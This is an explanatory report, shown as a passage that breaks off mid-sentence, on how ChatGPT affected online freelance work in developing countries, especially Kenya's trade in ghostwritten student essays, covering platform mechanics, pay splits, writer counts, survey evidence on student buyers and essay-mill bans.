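# How generative AI changed outsourced writing and coding gig work in developing economies

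## What online work did developing countries sell before ChatGPT?

Online freelancing, or online gig work, is paid work that a person does over the internet for a client, often in another country, one task or short contract at a time. The tasks include writing, translation, transcription, data entry, graphic design and programming. During the 2010s this work became a source of income for educated people in Kenya, India, Bangladesh, the Philippines and other developing countries, who sold it mostly to clients in richer countries. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request. Clients could then use it to get a rough version of much of this work for little or no money.

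*The Risks and Rewards of Online Gig Work At the Global Margins* (Graham, Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2017) traces the trade in outsourced work to the 1980s, when American companies such as General Electric began moving business processes to India. Workers then needed an employer, such as a call centre or data-processing firm, that held the contract with the foreign client. Freelance platforms, websites such as Upwork, Freelancer.com and Fiverr, made that employer unnecessary by letting a graduate in Nairobi, for example, deal directly with a shop owner in Ohio.

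Researchers usually sort the work into six classes: software development, creative and multimedia work, clerical work and data entry, sales and marketing support, professional services such as accounting, and writing and translation. *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (Wood, Graham and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a version of this list that puts "academic writing" next to copywriting under writing and translation. Kenya's trade in student essays was part of this larger market.

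### How a freelance platform works

Galdin and Silbert (2025), who had access to Freelancer.com's internal records, describe how hiring works there in *Making Talk Cheap*. A client publishes a job post with a short description, the skills needed and a price range. Freelancers search the posts, newest first, and apply with a bid (the price they want) and a short written proposal, which clients used to read for signs of ability. The site's software then ranks the applicants, mostly by their past record on the site and not by price. The client goes down the list, may message a few applicants, and hires one or none. The chosen freelancer has 46 hours to accept. When the job ends, the client and freelancer rate each other, and the client's rating affects how high the freelancer ranks for later jobs.

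Most contracts are fixed-price, meaning the client and freelancer agree on one sum for the whole task, sometimes split into stages. Between 2021 and 2024, clients on Freelancer.com posted 2.7 fixed-price jobs for every hourly one. Hourly work comes with monitoring. On the two platforms that Wood and colleagues studied, software logged keystrokes and took pictures of the worker's screen. One Kenyan freelancer had worked out that the software took a picture once every ten minutes, leaving nine minutes free for other things. Workers still often welcomed the monitoring because the platform guaranteed payment for monitored hours. Fiverr is best known for the reverse arrangement, in which freelancers advertise services at set prices and clients choose among them.

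Upwork earns its money from fees. *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank report (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023), lists the rates as of January 2023. Upwork kept 20% of the first $500 that a freelancer billed to a given client, 10% of the amount between $500 and $10,000, and 5% of anything above that. A freelancer who billed one client $1,000 therefore paid $150 in commission, while one who billed ten new clients $100 each paid $200. Freelancers also paid a small charge for each bid beyond their monthly allowance.

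Newcomers fared worst because they had no ratings, so they ranked low and got few chances to earn any. Some worked for established freelancers who had won more jobs than they could do alone. Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta (2017), in *Digital labour and development*, interviewed a Filipino transcriber who got most of her work this way. The intermediaries gave her two to four hours for a job that an ordinary client would have given her days to finish, and paid her a small fraction of what they received. Such arrangements make losses harder to count, since platform records show what the account holder earned but not what the person who did the work was paid.

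### Who bought, who sold, and how many there were

Buyers were mostly in rich countries and sellers mostly in poorer ones. In Galdin and Silbert's data on English-language jobs priced in US dollars on Freelancer.com in 2019, clients in four rich countries posted about half of the jobs: the United States (25.5%), Australia (11%), Britain (9.5%) and Canada (5%). India had 28% of the freelancers, Pakistan 7%, the Philippines 5%, Indonesia 4% and Bangladesh 3%. Clients in India also posted 8.5% of the jobs, so the division between rich buyers and poorer sellers was only approximate.

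Other platforms had a similar pattern. The Online Labour Index, set up by Oxford researchers, tracks vacancies on the largest English-language sites. Using it, Datta and colleagues put high-income countries' share of demand at about 78%, with close to four in ten vacancies coming from the United States. India, Bangladesh and Pakistan together accounted for more than half the supply. Countries also specialised. In *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, Natarajan, Barua and colleagues report that the typical online freelancer in India worked in software, while Indonesians did more creative and multimedia work.

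How many people did this for a living is much harder to say, and the published numbers differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The largest come from the World Bank's *How Many Gig Workers Are There?*, a chapter of the 2023 report, which uses two methods:

- The research team collected the number of registered workers from platforms that disclosed it and predicted the rest from web traffic. They then divided by 1.83, because the average worker has accounts on that many sites. The result was 154 million people.
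- The team also surveyed 7,015 internet users in 17 countries, whom they reached through mistyped and abandoned web addresses, and asked whether they had done any online task for pay in the past year. Scaled up to the world, the answers gave 435 million.

The second number is questionable. When the team checked their method against official labour-force data from Vietnam, their count of all online workers, including occasional ones, was more than four times the official figure.

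Most people registered on online work platforms had no platform income to lose, so the number who had found work is more useful for studying lost income than the number registered. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How many online workers are there in the world?*, estimated 163 million registered profiles, but only about 14 million had ever obtained a job through the platform, and just 3.3 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. Freelancer.com's accounts suggest the same pattern. The company had more than 85 million registered users, including clients, and jobs on the site generated a little over $130 million in payments in its 2024 financial year, or about $1.50 per account.

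### Why pay was low, and why people wanted the work anyway

Demand for online work was growing before ChatGPT. The Online Labour Index rose by 41% between 2016 and early 2023. The supply of workers seems to have grown faster, helped by cheaper internet access and then by the pandemic, when many more people learned that remote work existed. Before ChatGPT, the average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's sample drew 29 applications. Graham (2017), in *Labour oversupply in the platform economy*, argued that the huge number of people who sign up but never find work makes it harder for everyone else to negotiate better pay.

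Graham and colleagues use the term "labour arbitrage" for clients buying work wherever it is cheapest. On a platform, clients can do this in minutes, and workers can see it happening. A Vietnamese software tester told the interviewers that she looked at what Filipinos were charging and set her rate below theirs. A Filipino virtual assistant started at $8 an hour, found few clients, and dropped the rate to $4 and then $3.50.

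"Skill arbitrage" means that someone with a degree, in a city with few suitable employers, can go online and sell their skills to whichever client anywhere pays most. A former university lecturer in Manila was earning $600 a month from online marketing work, almost three times their old salary, for 25 to 30 hours a week. Kim-Ly, a Vietnamese accountant in the study, left a bank for online data work at $8 an hour and made four times as much. The client then cut the rate to $6 and later ended the contract without warning. Kim-Ly's next job paid $4 an hour, which on the same hours would still have been about double the bank pay.

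Surveys also suggest that online work paid relatively well. Online workers in Bangladesh told Datta and colleagues that they earned an average of 82,943 taka a month from platforms, about five times the average household income of 16,000 taka. But the earnings are self-reported and the household figure dates from 2016. A better comparison comes from the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where 41% of online workers earned under $200 a month, against more than 90% of workers in the informal economy (jobs without formal contracts or benefits). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and marital status.

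Wood and colleagues surveyed 679 online workers in Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. The average respondent earned $165 a week and spent 16 hours a week looking for work, which was 39% of their total working time. These figures imply a week of about 41 hours, including the search, and earnings of roughly $4 an hour. More than half of the respondents said there was not enough work. Among people doing low-skilled tasks, those near the top of the earnings range made 19 times as much as those near the bottom.

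These findings probably make the work look better than it was. That survey included only people who had completed a job in the previous two months, so it left out those who had tried and given up. Online work seems to have paid well by local standards for those who managed to get it.

Clients also considered more than price, and a good record could help a freelancer beat the lowest bidder. In the same coding sample from Freelancer.com, the lowest bidder won only 24% of the jobs that clients awarded before ChatGPT.

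### How Kenya built policy on this work

Until 2009, Kenya and the rest of East Africa relied entirely on satellite links, which were slow and expensive. Undersea fibre-optic cables reached the Kenyan coast that year, and broadband became cheap enough for an individual to work online from home. Salaried jobs for educated young people were already scarce. The official unemployment rate understates the problem because it counts a graduate who sells phone credit by the roadside as employed. *Addressing supply side constraints for digital work creation* (2026), a study of Kenya, gives a national rate of only 5.3% but describes youth unemployment as very high.

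Kenya's government treated online work platforms as an export market. In 2016 it launched Ajira, which trained young people, many of them graduates, to find and do online work. Charities and development agencies ran similar schemes. The Norwegian Refugee Council and the International Trade Centre taught skills such as data entry, translation and graphic design to young refugees at Dadaab, a camp in eastern Kenya. Graduates of the course formed a cooperative that registered as an agency on Upwork. In 2022 the ICT ministry joined a pilot with a transcription company to prepare young people for "virtual gigs". The same year the government adopted a ten-year National Digital Masterplan, whose aims included digital skills and digital business.

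Other countries had plans similar to Kenya's. Nigeria started its own programme in 2013, and Malaysia aimed to have 340,000 people doing small online jobs by 2020. Online work is an appealing way for governments to create jobs because it doesn't require factories or visas.

Even before ChatGPT, training programs for online work had a weakness. They added sellers, but the number of buyers depended on businesses in places like Texas or London that no Kenyan ministry could influence. One trained graduate may well take a job that would have gone to someone in Manila, but if every poor country trains its graduates, they mostly bid against each other. The courses also taught largely clerical, text-based skills, because beginners could learn them quickly.

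### Substitution, complementarity and exposure

Research on what happened next often refers to substitution and complementarity. **Substitution** means that a client uses AI instead of paying a person for the same task. For example, a shop owner who once bought ten product descriptions for $50 now has a chatbot write them. **Complementarity** means that AI makes a worker's labour more useful, so demand for it rises. For example, a designer who can show a client six drafts in the time two used to take may win more business.

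AI that speeds up writers complements them only if clients order enough extra work. If a chatbot halves the time an article takes and clients respond to the lower cost by ordering three times as many, writers gain. If clients order the same number as before, half of the writing hours disappear, and the price is likely to fall too, because dozens of bidders compete for each job. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that AI is most likely to replace workers on simple tasks it does well, such as writing text for search engines. Where AI is equally capable but the job depends on context and experience, as in product design, they expect it to help the worker instead. They held only three interviews with freelancers for each of two groups of tasks in each country, which is too few to settle the matter, but the distinction is useful.

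**AI exposure** is a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. Researchers calculate it by judging each task in the occupation. The score is a prediction, and it doesn't show whether a writer will lose clients or produce more. Programming, for example, scored high on some measures, but *Has ChatGPT affected online labour demand?*, a post by the Online Labour Observatory, which publishes the Online Labour Index, found no clear change in the number of software jobs after ChatGPT's release.

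### Measuring a loss with difference-in-differences

That post compares average demand before ChatGPT with average demand after it. This simple comparison can easily mislead because demand was already changing. Clerical jobs fell too, but the Online Labour Observatory points out that they had begun to fall before ChatGPT existed. Overall demand for online work jumped during the pandemic, then dropped in the third quarter of 2022, months before the chatbot's release. Datta and colleagues thought the war in Ukraine was the likely cause of that drop.

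Difference-in-differences is the standard way around this. The researcher takes a group of jobs that AI should affect and a second group that it should affect much less, and compares how much each changed over the same period. Here is an invented example, in which "manual work" stands for jobs such as filming that a text generator cannot do:

| Monthly job posts | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
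|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Manual work | 100 | 95 | −5 |

The formula is:

Effect = (writing after − writing before) − (manual after − manual before)

With these numbers, the calculation is (70 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −30 − (−5) = −25. This method attributes 25 of the 30 lost posts to ChatGPT and the other 5 to a general slowdown, while a plain before-and-after comparison would attribute all 30 to ChatGPT. Writing posts are 26% below the 95 expected without ChatGPT (70 ÷ 95 = 0.74). Published studies usually do the same calculation with a regression, a statistical model that handles many job categories and months at once.

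The estimate depends on the **parallel-trends assumption** that, without ChatGPT, writing posts would have changed by the same amount as manual-work posts did. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, but the assumption is more believable if the two groups rose and fell together for a year or two before the release. It could still be wrong. Suppose lockdowns had inflated demand for blog posts more than demand for filming, and writing posts would have fallen to 85 anyway. Then ChatGPT removed 15 posts, and the estimate of 25 is much too high.

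The comparison group must also be one that ChatGPT did not affect. The method understates the damage to writing if ChatGPT also reduced job posts for manual work, and overstates the damage if companies used the money they saved on text to buy more video.

A loss of 25 job posts does not translate directly into lost income, because some posts never lead to a hire and a satisfied client can rehire the same freelancer without posting again. Studies that measure earnings avoid this problem, but they can understate the harm. Writers who lose work may start bidding for other jobs and push down pay in the comparison group, which narrows the gap between the two groups.

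## How did Kenya's essay-writing industry work, and who earned what?

The evidence on Kenya's trade in student essays comes from interviews, small surveys and news reports. Counts of job posts and platform earnings miss most of the trade because much of it ran through websites that researchers don't track, and the person who wrote an essay often had no account on any site.

In contract cheating, a student has someone else do assessed work, usually for money, and submits it as their own. Essay mills are businesses that sell students made-to-order coursework written by freelancers. Kenyans call the job "academic writing", and by the late 2010s it was probably the most common kind of online work in the country. *The 3 a.m. Phone Call* (Melia, Wahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 phone survey in which 40% of Kenyan online workers wrote for students abroad. Another 26% wrote articles and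 product descriptions for websites, and 18% did transcription.

### From order to delivery

Students placed orders through websites that advertised tutoring or homework help, where they opened an anonymous profile and posted the subject, page count and deadline. According to the BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat* (around 2021), many of these sites operated from the United States or Eastern Europe, and nearly all the writers' profile pictures showed white faces. Officially, some sites sold only research help. Essay JedII told CBS News, for *As online education grows, the business of cheating is booming*, that students should not submit its products as finished papers, but that it could not control what buyers did with them.

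Next, an account holder in Kenya took the job. Some sites tested applicants and others restricted access by region, so writers commonly bought an existing account in a Facebook group. Philemon, a 25-year-old science researcher in Nairobi, told The World, an American public-radio programme, in January 2020 that he had paid $800 for an account with a high rating and more than 200 completed assignments. Kennedy, a former teacher who spoke to the BBC, had bought more than ten accounts, some for as much as $4,550. Other writers pooled their money to share an account. Many accounts carried a false American, British or Australian identity, and the holders used software to hide that they were in Kenya.

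Some accounts required the holder to bid for each job. With the more lucrative "take" accounts, the holder could claim a job directly from the list, and some allowed several claims at once. Melia and colleagues saw one for sale that could hold 65 jobs at a time. Since most jobs were due within a day or two, one person could not have completed that many, and the researchers concluded that the sites knew they were dealing with teams.

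The account holder then passed the job to a writer, often through a Facebook or WhatsApp group, at a fixed rate per page. More than half the demand came from the United States, where students tended to post orders and ask for changes in the late afternoon or evening, which was between midnight and 6 a.m. in Kenya. The writer researched and wrote the essay overnight and sent it to the account holder, who delivered it under the account's name. The student's rating went to the account, so the writer gained no reputation to help them win the next job.

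Subcontracting could fail. An American student offered Philemon $30 for an econometrics assignment and would not pay more, so Philemon looked for someone cheaper to do it. A few hours before the deadline, the subcontractor said the assignment was too difficult. The site temporarily suspended Philemon's account.

Someone who bought an account could lose the whole investment if the site closed it permanently. Melia (2020) reports in *African Jobs in the Digital Era* that sites shut accounts after a run of poor ratings, or when the holder could not supply a photograph with matching identity papers. Other buyers lost their money because the seller changed the password after the sale. A beginner on $2.50 a page would have had to write 320 pages to earn the price of Philemon's account.

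Kenyan writers commonly worked for a more established freelancer, as the Filipino transcriber did. Online writers surveyed by Melia and colleagues in February 2023 estimated, on average, that 68% of people in their trade worked under someone else and had no account of their own. Successful account holders typically had three to ten casual writers, mostly university students. Many lived around Kahawa, a suburb near Kenyatta University on the northern edge of Nairobi, where newcomers could learn the work from people already doing it.

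### How the price was divided

American students paid $20 to $50 a page, according to an undated CBS News report. Account owners typically took 75%, and the writers under them could earn as little as $5 a page. Charles, who had been writing for more than ten years, told The World in 2020 that a Kenyan writer might earn only $6 for a page that cost the student $40. The websites took more than 30%, according to Philemon, or as much as half, according to the BBC.

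These figures are consistent if the account owner took 75% of what remained after the website's cut. Suppose a student pays $40 for a page. If the site keeps half, the account owner receives $20, keeps $15 and pays the writer $5. If the site keeps 30%, the account owner receives $28, keeps $21 and pays the writer $7. Charles's $6 falls between the two. But he did not say how much of the other $34 went to the site and how much to an account owner, so this division is only an illustration.

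Beginners earned less, usually about $2.50 a page, which was the rate in an advertisement that Melia copied from a private Facebook group in April 2018. Writers publicly shamed account holders who offered less than 200 shillings (about $2) a page, so that rate worked as an informal minimum wage. David, a final-year student in the BBC report, was getting 250 shillings ($2.28) a page and could write 15 pages in a day, which would earn him about $34. But he had written around 360 essays in two years, or 15 a month, so unless the essays were very long, he can't have had many days like that.

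Writers therefore tried to win clients of their own. If a student paid a writer $20 directly for that $40 page, the student would save half the price and the writer would earn more than three times Charles's $6. A satisfied client might also stay for years and recommend the writer to friends. William, an account holder who spoke to CBS News, had completed one student's bachelor's degree, was working on the same student's master's, and had been promised the PhD.

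The websites hid writers' and students' identities from each other to prevent direct contact. Charles said that a site would almost always fire a writer it caught contacting a student.

Some writers advertised openly to students. *Profiling the international academic ghost writers who are providing low-cost essays* (Lancaster, 2019) examined the public listings of 96 low-cost providers, most of them in Kenya. They charged an average of $31.73 per 1,000 words, or roughly $9 a page, which was cheaper than a traditional essay mill and about four times David's rate. But together they had sold only about $270,000 of essays, an average of about $2,800 each. The higher rate was of limited use without steady orders, and the large websites controlled most of the orders.

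### What a month's work paid

News reports on the trade tend to feature its most successful people. The New York Times interviewed a student named Mbugua for a 2019 story, which The Independent also carried. She earned $320 in her best month, more than she had ever made before. According to the New Straits Times version of the story, successful writers earned up to $2,000 a month, while Kenya's average income per person was about $1,700 a year.

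The surveys suggest that Mbugua's income was much closer to the norm. Half of the active online workers in the 2018 survey earned 25,000 shillings (about $250) a month or less, and incomes from essays, web articles and transcription were similar. In February 2023, 80% of the writers Melia and colleagues surveyed reported earning between $150 and $380 a month from online writing.

| Who | Position | Monthly income | Source |
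|---|---|---|---|
| Most online workers surveyed | Mixed | $200–400 | Melia and colleagues, 2018 survey |
| Mbugua | Student writer | $320 in her best month | The Independent, 2019 |
| Philemon | Account holder who also wrote | Up to $1,000 | The World, 2020 |
| Kennedy | Account holder with a team | About $1,360 | BBC, around 2021 |
| William | Account holder | Over $2,000 | CBS News, undated |

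True incomes may have been higher, because some interviewees said better-paid writers understated their earnings to avoid attention from the tax authority. Even the typical 2018 income of $250 a month comes to $3,000 a year, well above the national average per person, although that average includes children and others with no earnings.

Kennedy's figures also raise doubts about how widely the 75% cut applied. He said his writers completed up to 200 essays and online exams a month. If he made $1,360 in such a month, he kept less than $7 per job, far below three quarters of the price of even a short essay. Perhaps he rarely had 200 jobs in a month, or he understated his income. Account holders who competed for cheap orders may also have kept a much smaller share than William did.

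### Were there really 40,000 writers in Nairobi?

The Guardian's *Inside the world of Kenya's 'shadow scholars' paid to write essays* (2025) gives an estimate of 40,000 ghostwriters in Nairobi alone. The number appeared earlier in *Kenya's "Fake Essay" Writers and the Light they Shine* (2021) by Kingori, a sociologist at Oxford. She wrote of "conservative estimates of over 40,000 known writers" and cited three works: a Kenyan news article, a 2016 paper on companies that write dissertations, and a 2019 conference paper by Melia and three co-authors.

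Melia's team combined their 2018 survey with platform data and estimated that Kenya had 36,452 online workers of all kinds, with a statistical range of 25,000 to 53,700. If 40% of them were academic writers, as in the survey, there were about 14,600 writers. Workers in the study guessed, on average, that the share was about two thirds, which would give roughly 24,000. Even at the top of the range, a two-thirds share gives fewer than 36,000 writers, and they did not all live in Nairobi. Siasa Place's *Working for the ghost*, for example, describes a man in Kisumu, in western Kenya, who had bought a writing account and stayed alert at night to bid.

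The most likely explanation is that a rounded count of all Kenyan online workers was mistaken for a count of essay writers in the capital, though this is an inference. The smaller numbers are also uncertain. Melia's team found people through social media groups and lists of trainees, so the 40% may be far from the true share. Melia's earlier minimum estimate of 25,000 online workers started from 2,500 Kenyan accounts that earned money on the main legal platforms within 28 days. He doubled this because the data covered about half of platform traffic, then multiplied by five, a factor based on his own judgement, to allow for subcontracted writers, foreign-registered accounts and essay sites.

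The survey evidence best fits a total of 15,000 to 25,000 active essay writers in Kenya in 2018, though other sources don't settle the number. Walker (2019), in *The White-Collar Hustle*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on Kenya's academic writers, calls their exact number unknown and cites an estimate of 20,000. One Facebook group had more than 170,000 members, according to Prothom Alo's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* That count included students, and members didn't necessarily have work.

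Revenue totals are guesses, and it is often unclear whether they refer to Kenya or the world. In 2019 K24 TV, a Kenyan broadcaster, repeated a British newspaper's figure of £100 million, while Citizen Digital's *University students in Europe, US paying Kenyans to do their academic work* repeated a figure of $1 billion from the BBC. The Guardian wrote of billions of dollars a year. Multiplying the number of writers by their income is hardly more reliable, since the result could be anywhere from $45 million a year (15,000 writers earning $250 a month) to $480 million (40,000 writers earning $1,000 a month).

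There is very little evidence on neighbouring Uganda and Tanzania. The Ismaili's *The internet creates new kinds of work, but patterns of inequality persist* lists essays for students among the online tasks that Africans do, and mentions a Tanzanian student who trains freelancers, but doesn't link that student to essay writing. Essay writers may well have worked in both countries without attracting the researchers and reporters who went to Nairobi.

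### Who the writers were, and how they judged the work

Most writers were students or recent graduates. In the 2018 survey, the median academic writer was 23, and more than 80% of online workers had attended or were attending university. Walker studied 27 current and former writers, mainly through WhatsApp interviews. These writers used the work to earn money during their degrees, get by when they had no other job, or top up a salary.

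Walker calls this a "white-collar hustle", meaning informal, insecure work that still teaches skills and pays. In Walker's view, these graduates were busy finding ways to earn, rather than stuck waiting for adult life to begin, as some scholars of African youth describe graduates without formal jobs. The writers had gone to university because a degree was supposed to lead to a secure living. When it didn't, they made money by using what they had learned there to undermine other universities' degrees, an irony Walker points out.

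Women made up only 13% of the academic writers in the 2018 survey, but the survey may have missed some, since about 30% of those who responded to Walker's social media advertisement were women. Night work was one barrier, because husbands and parents objected to it and many women had children to look after. Another was dependence on male account holders. Grace, a writer from Kisii, told Melia's team that many women quit because these men wanted "something in return" for jobs.

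The term "shadow scholar" comes from Dave Tomar, an American who wrote essays for other students and published a memoir about it in 2012. Tomar chose the label himself and went on to a career in journalism under his own name. The Kenyan writers whom Kingori interviewed in 2019 disliked it. Sylvia said that a shadow has no effect on anything, whereas Kenyan writers were helping thousands of people to get degrees, research grants and promotions. "In fact they are the shadows of us!" she said. George preferred "intellectual surrogates". The Kenyan writers could not mention this work when they applied for formal jobs.

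Kingori's article quotes only three writers and doesn't give the number interviewed, so it can't show how common such pride was. Other writers were ashamed or uneasy. Kennedy felt "morally compromised" but said survival came first. William was not proud of the work and wanted to leave. Several worried about nursing assignments in particular. Philippa, who has a master's in public health and wrote nursing assignments, told Kingori it sometimes felt wrong because her clients would be treating real patients. A writer the BBC calls John thought the trade should be abolished.

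Most of the writers liked the job, though. In Melia and colleagues' 2023 survey, 92% said they would recommend online work to others, and more than half would have turned down an office job at the same pay, usually because they valued the freedom. This survey, too, probably missed many writers who had quit.

Universities regard contract cheating as fraud. Lancaster, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told The Guardian that it gives students awards they don't deserve and is unfair to the majority who do their own work. David Rettinger, an American professor of ethics, warned CBS News that it produces professionals who lack the skills their degrees certify. England banned essay mills in 2022, and a former British skills minister called the trade an "insidious crime", according to Times Higher Education's *‘The Shadow Scholars’* (2025). Gladys Nyachieo, a sociologist at Nairobi's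 Multimedia University, tells her students that the work is unethical but puts most of the responsibility on the rich countries whose students pay for it.

Kingori agrees that the consequences are serious, since future doctors and lawyers are getting qualifications through other people's work. She thinks it is unjust that capable Kenyans can't do such work under their own names. That is a good argument about the job market the writers faced, but not a defence against the charge of fraud. Students deceive by claiming they wrote the essays, and better essays make that claim more convincing.

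## Why did students pay for essays, and how did a free chatbot change the choice?

A student who bought an essay got a grade and some free evenings, and took a small risk of serious trouble. Economists describe such decisions with a model they first applied to crime. Under this model, a student buys an essay if

G + T > P + (p × D) + M

where

- G is the value of the better grade, compared with handing in their own work
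- T is the value of the time saved
- P is the price
- p is the chance of detection, and D is the damage the penalty would do
- M is the moral cost, meaning how bad the student feels about cheating.

Every term in this model is an amount of money. Few students make this calculation, but the model helps show what a chatbot changed. The chatbot cut the price of an essay to almost zero, and it also affected the grade, the time saved, the risk and perhaps the guilt.

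### What students said they would pay

Rigby, Burton and colleagues (2015), in *Contract cheating & the market in essays*, tested most of these terms on 90 undergraduates at three British universities. They chose courses with a large written assignment due in two or three weeks and asked the students to imagine buying it. Each student saw eight sets of three essays and could choose one or none from each set. The essays differed in grade, price (£25 to £100), chance of detection (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100) and penalty (zero for the course unit, or repeating the year). The students also chose between gambles for real cash, which measured their appetite for risk.

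Half of the students bought at least one essay, and seven bought one every time. The researchers' statistical model divided the students into a group that would hardly ever buy and a group that would buy if the terms were good. In the willing group, students who expected a first (the top British grade) for their own work would pay £93 for a first-class essay when the risk and penalty were lowest. They gained no marks, so £93 is roughly what the time saved was worth to them, minus their moral reluctance and a very small risk. Students who expected a third, the lowest pass, would pay £277 for the same essay, so the better grade was worth an extra £184 to them.

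Risk had a strong effect on an essay's value. When an essay carried a 1-in-100 chance of repeating the year, its estimated value was never reliably above zero, even for the willing group. The model assumes that students multiply the chance of being caught by the penalty, but they seem to have given a remote chance of a severe penalty more weight than that. The paper's estimates imply that changing the penalty from zero marks to repeating the year took about £84 off an essay's value when the chance of detection was 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, the same change should have taken off £840, but it took off only about £175. These figures are rough because there were so few students.

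Students who spoke English as an additional language were also more likely to buy essays. Of these 18 students, 15 bought at least once, compared with 30 of the other 72.

The experiment doesn't show that half of students would buy essays. No one paid for the essays, and the researchers guaranteed their quality, which no real seller could do. On the other hand, academics supervised the sessions on campus, so some students may have hidden their interest. None of the 90 students expected to fail, although failing students have the most to gain.

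Students who publicly sought a writer offered much less than the large websites charged. Times Higher Education's *Contract cheating requests ‘blatant and wide-ranging’* describes an analysis of 1,579 Twitter messages in which the average offer was $33.32 per 1,000 words, or about $9 a page. Lancaster found that low-cost sellers charged nearly the same amount, $31.73.

### How many students bought essays

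Far fewer students admit to buying work than say they might. Across 65 studies covering 54,514 students between 1978 and 2016, 3.5% said they had paid someone to do an assignment. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%. Some of that rise may reflect where the surveys were done, since more of the recent samples with high rates came from outside North America.

The surveys were also weak. Most relied on volunteers, and more than half did not report promising anonymity. In the surveys that gave enough detail to calculate a response rate, only about 6% of the students approached answered. Students who have bought an essay have good reason to ignore a survey about it, so the true share of buyers was probably higher than students admitted.

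An Australian team tried to get more honest answers in a survey of 4,098 students at 12 institutions, which Curtis (2021) describes in *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*. The team gave money to charity for every response, and told half of the students that truthful answers would earn a larger donation for their chosen charity. They scored truthfulness with Bayesian truth serum, which, according to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’*, gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

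With this incentive, about two and a half times as many students admitted to submitting work they had bought. The team combined the admissions with students' guesses about how many others cheated and how many cheats would admit it, and estimated that 8% had paid for an assignment, against 2% to 4% in earlier surveys. The estimate is less reliable than a count because it depends partly on what students believe about each other, but it is the best available figure for a whole country. It suggests that only a small minority of students paid for work.

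Curtis also estimates that universities failed to catch more than 95% of these students, so p was low for a typical buyer. The penalty was often mild as well. Rigby and colleagues point out that many universities gave a first offence a lighter penalty than a zero for the unit.

In pooled surveys of 1,378 students, 62.5% of those who had outsourced an assignment had done so more than once. These repeat buyers numbered only about 30, but the finding fits the Kenyan writers' accounts of clients who stayed for years. If this pattern holds more widely, a writer who lost one customer to a chatbot usually lost several orders.

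### Easy to sell, hard to trust

Almost anyone could start selling essays on Fiverr, where Lancaster found the low-cost sellers, because a newcomer needs little more than an account and a description of the service. Between June 2016 and October 2018, the number of active sellers in search results for "write essay" more than doubled, and the average advertised price fell to $5.73 per 1,000 words. That is about $1.60 a page, less than the $2 that Kenyan writers treated as a minimum. The average uses each seller's cheapest option, so some of these prices were probably bait. Even so, competition among writers was already pushing prices down four years before ChatGPT.

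Becoming a middleman was also easy. Someone could buy a ready-made essay-mill website cheaply and pass every order to a writer who charged less, according to BioMed Central's *How cheap essays are big business* (2020).

Buyers faced a market full of what economists call lemons, faulty goods that look fine until after the sale. Rigby and colleagues distinguish badly written essays, which the student may notice on delivery, from copied essays, which the student may learn about from the university. PayPal would not refund either kind. Students compared sellers on internet forums, but dishonest companies seem to have flooded these with false claims. Essays that academics bought or examined were usually close to the pass mark, whatever grade the seller had advertised. Some sellers blackmailed customers by threatening to report them.

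Students had few ways to judge a seller other than by the account's rating, which helps to explain why a Kenyan writer would pay $800 for a highly rated account.

A chatbot avoids much of this problem. The student can read the essay before deciding whether to use it, ask for another version, and lose no money if both are bad. No seller knows the student's name, either. Chatbots also produce bad essays, such as ones with invented references, and students who can't write the essay themselves are the least able to spot these faults.

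### What the bans did

Governments mostly tried to stop the sellers. A legal study, *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, counts 17 American states with laws against essay selling. California's dates from 1976. In Florida the offence carries up to 60 days in jail or a fine of up to $500. Maryland even prohibits selling help with research if the seller knows the student will hand in the paper largely unchanged. Yet more than half the demand for Kenyan writers came from the United States, so these laws left a large market.

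England's ban on commercial essay-writing services for students became law in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. It applies to anyone who provides or advertises them. A disclaimer telling students not to submit the work is not by itself a defence. According to Education Hub's *Essay mills are now illegal* (2022), the skills minister also wrote to internet platforms asking them to help keep the advertisements offline.

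Few people expected many trials. Before the law passed, the higher-education site Wonkhe pointed out that most essay mills were abroad and that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service, not an education regulator, would have the power to prosecute. An official quoted by Times Higher Education thought prosecutors had a less obvious reason than a regulator to bring a case. Carrigan's *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?* quotes a later BBC report that neither the Crown Prosecution Service nor the Department for Education had any record of an offence reaching a first court hearing.

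Australia's regulator arranged for internet providers to block 40 essay websites, which had been getting about half a million visits a month in 2022. The sites probably lost some customers, but students could still find writers through social media.

None of these measures changed p × D much. England's law doesn't make the student liable, so buyers still risked punishment only from their university. Bans could make sellers harder to find, and they may have made buying an essay feel more wrong, because essay mills could no longer assure students that the service was legal. But students deterred by these measures could soon use a chatbot instead. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* argues that some of these laws, though written with essay mills in mind, are broad enough to cover general-purpose chatbots.

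### An illustrative example

Suppose a student needs a five-page essay. An essay site charges $30 a page, or $150, which is within the range American students paid. A chatbot costs nothing. The other numbers here are invented. The penalty for being caught would do $2,000 of damage, and the bought essay has a 1% chance of being detected. The chatbot's essay earns a slightly lower grade and takes some time to check and correct.

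| | Bought essay | Chatbot, 2% chance of detection | Chatbot, 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better grade (G) | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Time saved (T) | $200 | $160 | $160 |
| Price (P) | −$150 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected penalty (p × D) | −$20 | −$40 | −$200 |
| Moral cost (M) | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 |
| **Net gain** | **$80** | **$120** | **−$40** |

Before ChatGPT, this student buys the essay and comes out $80 ahead. With a chatbot available, the student is better off using it if the chance of detection is below 4%, even though its essay is worse, but goes back to the essay site if the chance is above 4%.

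The site could keep the customer by cutting its price. At a 2% chance of detection, it would have to charge no more than $110, or $22 a page. Now suppose the chatbot improves until its essay earns the same grade and saves as much time. The bought essay's only remaining advantage is a lower risk, and the most the site can charge is

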